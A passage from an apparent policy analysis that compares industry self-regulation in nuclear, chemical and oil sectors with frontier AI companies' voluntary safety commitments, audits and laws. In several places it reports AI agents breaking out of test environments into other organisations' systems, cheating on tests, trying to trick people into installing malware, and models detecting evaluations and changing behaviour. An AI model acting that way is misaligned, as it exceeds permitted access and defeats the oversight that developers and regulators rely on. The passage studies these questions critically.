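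Having a regulator is not enough to make members comply. Chemical companies had to deal with EPA throughout, but their association had no procedure for reporting a lagging member to it, while INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants. A voluntary program can also take the place of the regulator. Electric utilities, some of which also own nuclear plants, opposed rules on the toxic ash from burning coal and adopted a voluntary "Action Plan" instead, and EPA stepped back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons. The spill shows the risk of relying on a plan with no regulator behind it, though one spill can't show how well utilities in general followed the plan.

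INPO and the distributors' program differ most clearly from early Responsible Care in having an effective penalty and an outsider able to apply it. These features don't guarantee success, as the mixed results of ISO 14001 and the later version of Responsible Care show. Auditors in those programs check only management systems, while INPO's inspectors also look at how well the plant is running.

### Why associations rarely punish

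Lenox notes that antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to boycott a company or charge it more because it ignores their code, and that fines are likely to worry regulators. An association can therefore use only penalties that its members have accepted voluntarily, and a member can escape those by resigning. Lenox suggests that the government could let leading chemical companies charge more for the materials they sell to companies outside a program. But companies allowed to coordinate prices to support a safety program might use the permission to raise prices generally or keep out new competitors.

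Antitrust law does not forbid every penalty, however. Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, said in his speech *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that the authorities would not accept programs designed to exclude innovative rivals or restrict competition. But he also warned against "exaggerated or outdated" readings of the law that would block well-intended programs, and said that clear and fair procedures help to prevent abuse. Another speech published by the FTC describes how enforcers became more receptive to self-regulation as they came to understand its benefits. The distributors' association was subject to the same law when it ended 12 memberships. Antitrust law therefore explains the absence of fines in Responsible Care better than it explains the absence of expulsions.

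A more general obstacle is that trade associations depend on members' dues, so every expulsion reduces their income, and strict rules may drive other members away. Nash describes associations as constantly battling for members. A company that leaves can still benefit from much of what the association's lobbying achieves, which makes leaving easier.

INPO depends on its members' money too, but they can't easily leave, so it can spend far more than Responsible Care did at first. Its budget for 2010 was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor, and it had about 400 employees. Responsible Care started with a staff of three. INPO also matches the industry's salaries so that its inspectors know as much as the people they inspect.

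Many associations exist mainly to lobby. A lobbyist wants to speak for as much of the industry as possible and present it in a good light, while an inspector has to look for its failures. The nuclear industry separates these jobs. The Nuclear Energy Institute represents it in Washington, while INPO inspects its plants and is, in Ellis's words, "not an industry advocate".

### Whether an oil lobby group could run a safety body

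The American Petroleum Institute (API) was both the oil industry's main lobbyist and the author of many of its safety standards. The Department of the Interior had adopted many of these standards as federal regulations. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers, the oil spill commission asked whether the industry should have a safety body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and whether API could run it.

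Industry officials told the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that lobbying had weakened the technical work of the American Petroleum Institute (API). One said that API's proposed standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. Because the government copied these standards, its regulations became weaker too.

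API had also resisted a requirement that every offshore company have a complete safety management system. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report* quotes the commission's account of how this began. In late 1991 API asked the regulator to wait while it wrote its own standard. The regulator agreed, and the standard API published in 1993 did not cover drilling rigs. The government made safety management systems compulsory only in 2010, after the spill.

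The commission recommended an independent safety institute to supplement government regulation. The institute's staff and experts on loan from the industry would inspect companies, and the institute would share what it learned with its members. Companies might have to report their audit scores to their boards and insurers. The commission thought an institute under API's control could not convince the public that the industry was changing.

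It expected that the oil industry would have to adapt INPO's design. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs, while drilling rigs move between locations and use equipment that companies want to keep secret from competitors. The oil industry is also more fragmented, and its executives wanted assurances that joint safety work would not expose them to antitrust claims. Ellis adds that nuclear utilities mostly served different regions and so competed less, and that one accident had shaken all of them. He says the medical industry and oil refiners have also explored the idea of having their own INPO.

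Insurance would put less pressure on companies offshore, at least under the law at the time. A company responsible for a spill had to pay the full cost of removing the oil, but the law capped its liability for other damage at $75 million unless the company had been grossly negligent or broken a regulation. The Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP tens of billions of dollars. An insurer that covers only a small part of the possible damage has less reason to charge careless companies more.

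The government could also apply pressure, because it controls access to offshore oil and could make membership in the safety institute a condition of drilling. The commission had some evidence that oil companies respond to the rules they work under. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked in offshore oil and gas was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both.

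## What frontier AI companies have promised and how far they have complied

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have signed three main sets of voluntary commitments since 2023. None requires membership in a trade association, so a company that ignores its promises has no membership to lose.

| Commitments | Signers | Main promise | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
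|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 15 companies, plus Apple in 2024 | Test models, protect them from theft and report on them | Nobody | None |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a frontier safety framework | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | An auditor that each company hires | None |

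Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed all three. Amazon and Microsoft signed the first two but not the Accord.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

Seven companies signed the first set of commitments in July 2023, and eight more signed in September. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts try to make a model behave dangerously before releasing it (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with governments and other companies. They also promised to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Five other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on each model, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

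The July version of these promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than the best of these without testing it and still comply. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

The commitments were also loosely worded. Companies agreed to "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, among other things, but the text did not define how much was enough. The White House did not set up any way to monitor what the companies did or to inform the public about it. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

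### Thirty questions for each company

The most thorough check came from outside the government. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. One question is whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak a model.

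Wang and colleagues gave a company a point on a question if its own public documents showed that it had taken the action described. They counted only what they could find by December 31, 2024, and did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis. Two of them independently scored every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the wording of the commitments evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

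The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Work on major social problems and educate the public | 35% |
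| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study's abstract gives 17% for model weights, while its detailed results give 23%. The figures differ because the results table gives Palantir, a data analysis company, a score of 100%, but another part of the study lists it among the 11 companies that scored zero. Counting Palantir as zero gives 17%. The overall average is about 53% either way.

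The 92% average for labeling is misleading because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images and received the points by default. Without this commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, helped by an industry standard for recording where content came from.

Some points were much easier to earn than others. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. They were also the only two with evidence of red-teaming for every type of risk on the White House's list.

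### Why early signers scored higher

| Date of signing | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

The first two groups signed two months apart and each had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cutoff, so time explains little of the difference between them. Apple had only five months. Wang and colleagues think the business practices of the first group, which signed in July, already fitted the commitments better. Early joiners also did better in Climate Challenge, the electric utilities' program, where they too differed from later joiners in ways other than timing.

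Inflection's result supports this. The company signed in July but scored 37%, below the average for the September group. The other six July signers averaged 74%. All six are members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 41%.

The Frontier Model Forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes guidance on how to meet voluntary commitments. But its members are large companies that build leading models, and they have more staff to test models and write about the results. About 3 of the 33 or 34 percentage points separating members from non-members come from the scoring itself, because one of the 30 points went to companies in a forum that shares information about risks, and most of those that got it did so through the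 Forum.

Some commitments also made little sense for some signers. A company that mostly uses other companies' models has few model weights to protect, so a low score on that commitment is a poor measure of how responsible it is. Wang and colleagues recommend writing different commitments for companies with different roles.

### When silence counts as failure

A company that kept a promise without publishing any evidence scored zero for it. For example, a company that searches its staff's computers for signs of theft but does not disclose this, partly to avoid helping thieves, would get the same score as a company with no security program. The 17% for model weights therefore measures how much companies disclosed about their security, and their actual security may have been better. But they could probably have disclosed more, since at least one company had publicly met each of the three requirements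 on weights.

Public reporting is different because companies had promised to publish, so not publishing for a covered model was itself a breach. Only five of the 16 companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, got the point for reporting safety evaluations. The other 11 did not necessarily breach the commitments, because Wang and colleagues scored each company's leading model whether or not it met the July definition, and some companies may not have released a model powerful enough to be covered.

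The scores can also be too generous. Most of the evidence is companies' own descriptions of their conduct, much like the yearly self-assessments in early Responsible Care. A company could also earn a point for one good step even if something else it did worked against that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

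Companies' own claims of success were sometimes even more generous. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards program for people who find security flaws but didn't show that the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better on this point by publishing a page that lists each commitment beside the steps it has taken, so outsiders at least know what to check.

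### What signing changed

Even with perfect information about the 16 companies, the study could not show whether the commitments worked, because it has no non-signers to compare them with and no scores from before July 2023. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing anything.

A better test would compare changes among signers and non-signers, as the studies of Responsible Care's certification did. It would score the companies' documents from before the commitments and apply the same questions to companies that did not sign. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral could serve as non-signers, since neither signed in 2023, although both signed at Seoul a year later.

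Comparing signers with non-signers would still be difficult because there are few non-signers, they chose not to sign, and they might have copied signers' safety practices. The 53% average is best read as a record of what companies could show they had done. It does not measure how much of that the commitments caused.

### Frontier safety frameworks after Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Some were from outside the United States, including Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

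Each company promised to publish a frontier safety framework, its own policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below its threshold.

This promise is stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments, but its force depends on what each company writes in its framework. One company might treat a model as too dangerous if it gives a novice useful help with making a biological weapon, while another might wait until the model can guide the novice through every step. Both could keep to their published frameworks while accepting very different levels of risk. Similarly, the US chemical industry's pollution code required members to reduce their releases but let them choose their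 own goals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Publication is easy to check, so this part of the Seoul promise has been a fairly clear success among leading Western developers.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, comparing them with risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or said clearly which capabilities would make it pause development.

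These scores depend on SaferAI's view of what a good framework contains. Mature industries can estimate risks from decades of accidents, while AI companies have no such record for the catastrophes they are trying to prevent. But the lack of clear conditions for pausing matters whatever one thinks of SaferAI's criteria, because without them nobody outside the company can tell when it has broken its promise.

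SaferAI graded only companies' written frameworks, so its grades don't show whether companies follow them. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, covers companies' conduct as well as their policies. In its December 2025 edition, no company scored above C+ overall. The Index relies on an expert panel and partly on what companies choose to disclose, so it can't fully separate poor practice from poor disclosure.

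### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

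In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

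This is close to the "assurance problem" that Gunningham described in the chemical industry, where a company will do its share only if the others do too. The argument has some force, because one company's pause would not stop the others, and most of the benefit of a safer industry would go to people outside the company that paused.

But rivals existed in 2023 as well, and a promise to pause regardless of what they did was valuable because keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Conditional promises also weaken one another. If three companies each promise to be as careful as the least careful of the others, one company's decision to cut corners releases all three from their promises. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, at least on paper, because they would stop the company from becoming as careless as a rival.

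Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether a company has relaxed a safeguard because it had to or because the safeguard was expensive. The company makes that judgment itself and has a commercial interest in the answer.

On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including some who usually want AI development to go faster.

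The statement is a judgment about Anthropic's strategy, not a finding that the company secretly broke a rule. Anthropic changed its policy openly, and it had the second-highest score in the study by Wang and colleagues, which covered the years before the change. A company can therefore document its safety work better than most of its rivals and still withdraw the promise that would have burdened it most.

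### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

The idea for the accord came from the industry. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a draft before a lunch at the White House, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Microsoft had scored 73% on the 2023 commitments and Amazon 67%, both above average, so the companies that stayed out were not simply those with the weakest records.

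Each signer promised four layers of controls, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into computer systems.
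2. An internal team to make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and to see that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

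Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links the promise about breaking into computer systems to disclosures by three of the signers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported models reaching beyond their test environments. This promise is the most concrete part of the Accord because an outsider could notice a break-in even if every internal document was in order.

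Otherwise the Accord mostly describes a system for managing risk. It sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be, and each company designs the controls that its auditor will assess. An auditor could therefore find that a company's controls work as designed even if they are too weak. Audits of Responsible Care's management systems have the same limitation.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Five of the six, for instance, committed to internal and external red-teaming in 2023. Crediting the Accord with everything the signers do from now on would exaggerate its influence, just as the 33/50 program's totals overstated its effect by including cuts that companies had made before it began.

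Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The same day, he promised that the government would not limit the technology's development. Companies would therefore have had little reason, at least then, to fear that he would respond to noncompliance with regulation.

Opinions outside the companies varied. Rugaber and colleagues quote Shri Narayanan, a computer engineer at the University of Southern California, who thought the Accord balanced innovation and regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but said that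 how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Zuckerberg presented the Accord as a start that the whole industry could agree to. That aim helps explain why the text is so general, because a demanding agreement would probably have had fewer signers. Even so, two of the largest companies in the field were not among the signers.

### Who oversees the Accord

The administration made a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responsible for following up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is also among its leaders.

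The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, whose subjects include "model control and accountability".

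Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, a defense official, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and other problems. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies against reporting incidents late, doing too little to fix them or avoiding responsibility for them. Participants at the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

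A reporting system could still help by promptly alerting officials to failures that a company might prefer to keep quiet. Under the 2023 commitments, outsiders had to search companies' websites for evidence of compliance. The reporting system will work only if companies report honestly or officials can find out about unreported incidents some other way.

A presidential order in June 2026 set up another voluntary arrangement, in which companies can let security agencies see the models with the greatest hacking abilities before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve a model or block its launch.

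### The first deadlines

The Accord originally had no dates, but on December 3, 2026, the task force met the six companies and they agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
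| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Dates make the promises easier to check. On January 1, anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor, and whom, and a refusal to answer would be informative. None of the 2023 commitments could be checked this simply.

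The deadlines apply only to setting up the arrangements, though. The auditors have no date by which they must finish their work, so a company could hire one on December 31 and receive the first report a year later without missing a deadline.

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their controls are due. Their board committees are supposed to review compliance by the same day as the standards, when they may not yet have an audit to read. The promise about the committees is also the weakest, because the companies "will aim to" have them meet by then, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

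How much the audits reveal will depend on details the published terms don't specify. A company could give its auditor access to its most powerful unreleased models and the records of failed tests, or only to a description of its procedures. It could hire a firm that specializes in testing AI or one that mainly checks paperwork. The company picks the auditor and presumably pays it, as members of Responsible Care do.

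Audit reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. Companies have good reason to keep parts of the reports secret, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help someone exploit them. But a short public statement of what the auditor examined and whether the company passed would reveal much less and would let outsiders compare the six signers.

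Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific, suit each company's role and allow the public to verify them. The Accord makes some progress on specificity by setting deadlines. It does little to suit each company's role, because Nvidia, whose main business is chips, signed the same text as Anthropic and OpenAI. Public verification depends on what the companies choose to disclose about their audits.

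## Does the chemical industry's experience apply to AI?

A critic could argue that AI companies' promises will change little because AI companies are in the same position as chemical companies were. Those companies shared one reputation, and outsiders could not see most of their safety work. Their association punished nobody for ignoring its code, and critics and officials went easier on companies that were members. Members then cut their pollution no faster than other companies.

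The last premise was doubtful even for chemicals, because the best evidence that officials went easier on members comes from the government's 33/50 program, not Responsible Care. The other three premises describe the chemical industry fairly well but fit AI companies to different degrees.

### A partly shared reputation

Most people could not tell one chemical company from another. AI companies are easier to tell apart because people use their products directly and know the companies by name. When eight state attorneys general went to court in October 2026 over harms they blamed on chatbots, they sued only OpenAI.

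Some blame still falls on the whole industry. After reports that AI agents had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, five state legislators addressed a warning to "the AI labs" in general, including those whose agents had done none of this (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects that an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island would damage every developer's reputation. It is unknown whether it would, but a study like Barnett and King's could test a milder version of this prediction by checking whether one AI company's accident lowers its rivals' share prices.

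A company whose own reputation is at stake keeps more of the benefit of behaving well, so it has less reason to free-ride. This should help most with harms that customers notice, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, and least with precautions they never see, such as protecting a model from thieves. Trout similarly argues that markets discipline companies better for accidents involving their products than for catastrophes that mostly hurt other people.

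### What outsiders can see

Anyone can test a model that a company has released, while a chemical plant's neighbors could not inspect its valves. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for dangerous behavior and published the results. But outsiders can't examine unreleased models, records of failed tests or a company's security.

AI also has nothing like the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which recorded the same facts about members and non-members every year. Without the TRI, nobody could have discovered that members of Responsible Care were improving no faster than other companies.

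Building such a record for AI would be harder than it was for chemicals because a model can behave differently during a test, whereas weighing a drum of solvent does not change its weight. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this. Making companies disclose more would therefore leave part of the problem in place. A public list of incidents, such as a model breaking into another organization's computers, would avoid some of the difficulty because it would record what models did outside tests.

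Government testing has not filled the gap so far. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes a letter in which Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about the administration's standards for judging whether a new model threatens national security. If senators can't find out what the standards are, customers are unlikely to learn how a model performed against them.

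### Few companies and strong rivals

King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms, while only six companies signed the White House Accord. Olson's theory predicts that smaller groups cooperate more easily, but six may not be small enough. In the earlier example, each firm's compliance cost it 3 and was worth 10 to the industry. If six firms shared that benefit equally, each would get 1.67 from its own compliance and would still shirk. The group would have to shrink to three before each firm's share, 3.33, exceeded the cost.

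Another advantage of a small group is that its members can watch each other. AI companies read each other's published frameworks and would quickly notice if a rival withdrew one. They are less likely to notice a rival quietly shortening its safety tests.

Rivalry, however, gives AI companies a stronger reason not to comply than chemical companies had. A chemical company that installed a scrubber lost some money but rarely lost its market. An AI company that holds back a model for six months may lose customers, investors and researchers to a competitor. Trout describes an "existential" race for market share that distorts how companies divide their research spending. He adds that companies will tend to do too little safety research because it has high fixed costs and much of the benefit goes to rivals. In the ten-firm example, rivalry would raise the cost of compliance above 3 whenever others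 don't comply.

AI companies can still show some restraint despite the race. Rugaber and colleagues report that, the day before the Accord, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The Accord's terms can't have required OpenAI to stop the rollout, since nobody had signed it yet. OpenAI may have acted out of caution, fear of lawsuits or concern for its reputation, and any of these could also motivate a company without a voluntary program.

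### What the early signers' scores can show

The first companies to sign the 2023 commitments later scored much higher than the second group to sign, which seems to be the opposite of adverse selection.

However, testing for adverse selection requires comparing companies that joined with companies that stayed out, and Wang and colleagues scored only those that joined. Suppose the first signers score 69, later signers 45 and companies that never signed 80. Early signers would then do better than late ones even though the program had attracted the worse companies overall. The published scores fit this case, but they also fit one in which the companies that never signed score 20 and the program has attracted the better companies.

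The scores resemble the pattern in Climate Challenge, but they aren't enough to call the late AI signers symbolic joiners. The White House approached the leading developers first, so the order of signing partly reflects the order of invitation, as it did in 33/50, where EPA started with the biggest polluters. Some of the promises also hardly applied to later signers that had few models of their own.

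Almost every leading US developer has now signed at least one set of commitments, so adverse selection matters less. If everyone joins, outsiders can't tell from a signature which companies are careful, and poor performers can't use it to look better than their rivals. The larger worry is then moral hazard, where companies relax because the industry appears to have dealt with the problem.

### How California makes companies keep their word

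The commitments themselves carry no penalty for breaking them, as in early Responsible Care. Rost compared six arrangements for overseeing AI and found that the leading developers' voluntary commitments had the weakest design. He rated the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices that use AI highest for accountability. Under those rules, the agency reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can order a recall. The ratings are one person's judgment, though he published his criteria so that others could check the ratings.

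Since 2026, laws have attached penalties to breaking some of the same promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1. Its strictest rules apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about how well they are doing so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

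The law leaves the content of the framework largely to the company. The company must explain how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law does not set them. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking this rule.

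Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to test every model for 60 days before release, and another promises to test each model "appropriately". If both stop after 40 days, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The penalty is also modest, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with just enough revenue for the strictest rules to apply, and far less for the largest developers.

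SB 53 also requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that doesn't name the companies. The TRI put pressure on polluters because it named each plant. An anonymous summary may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but customers and investors won't be able to use it to compare developers.

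### The EU's law and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it has made voluntary commitments. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine these models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines.

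The Act sets out these duties in general terms. In July 2025, independent experts appointed by the Commission finished a voluntary code of practice that explains how a company can meet them. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

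| | White House Accord | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The six signers | Large developers, signers or not | All developers offering covered models in the EU |
| Who decides what is safe enough | Each company | Mostly each company, in its own framework | The company at first, but the Commission can disagree |
| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

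For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, as much as the fines for 1,500 violations in California. The chance of getting caught matters too, and it depends on how many skilled people the Commission can assign to enforcement and how much they can learn about unreleased models.

These laws are the difference that most weakens the analogy with early Responsible Care. An AI company that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law, whereas chemical companies risked only embarrassment if they ignored the code. No such law covers the Accord's promises to hire an auditor and set up a board committee, unless a company also writes them into its framework.

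### Did signing help to stop a law?

On September 29, 2026, the day of the Accord, Senator Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act under a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Warner's office said that Republican Ted Cruz had objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Congress had reached a deadlock before the Accord was signed, although the timing suggests that the Accord gave opponents of the bill an excuse. Two weeks before the signing, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the Senate had also blocked a bill from John Kennedy,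 a Republican who used the same procedure as Warner. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that negotiations between the parties had stalled.

The Accord therefore did not cause the deadlock, though it may have helped prolong it. The companies' earlier promises might also have reduced the demand for a law, but one senator's objection can't show that, because he could have objected for many other reasons.

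Companies also had more direct ways to influence the government. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, played a key role in persuading the president not to sign an order in May that would have set up government testing of advanced models. Zuckerberg later drafted the Accord. The chemical association likewise lobbied against laws while it was developing Responsible Care. In both cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the voluntary program from that of the lobbying.

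A federal law would not necessarily hurt the companies. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the commerce secretary require developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws. A developer might accept a federal duty to avoid several different state ones, so its support for a law would not prove that it wanted strict rules.

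Any protection from legislation that the Accord provided may also be brief. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

### Scrutiny of companies that signed

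The EU offers advantages to companies that sign its code. In its 2025 guidance, the Commission said that signers would face a lighter administrative burden and that it would concentrate on checking whether they followed the code. Companies that did not sign could expect more requests for information. The Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signers that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The AI Act lets the Commission take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

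This gives signers some protection, but it differs from the unofficial relief that Innes and Sam found in the 33/50 program. The Commission announced it in advance, and signers have to give officials information in return. It would protect poor performers only if officials accepted the signature without reading the reports.

So far, signing the code does not seem to protect a company from investigation by the Commission. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had signed the code, and both had disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. Meta had refused to sign, and one of its models had also entered another company's systems during a test, but the report did not name Meta as a target. This comparison can't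 show that signing made an investigation more likely, because the incidents may have differed in seriousness.

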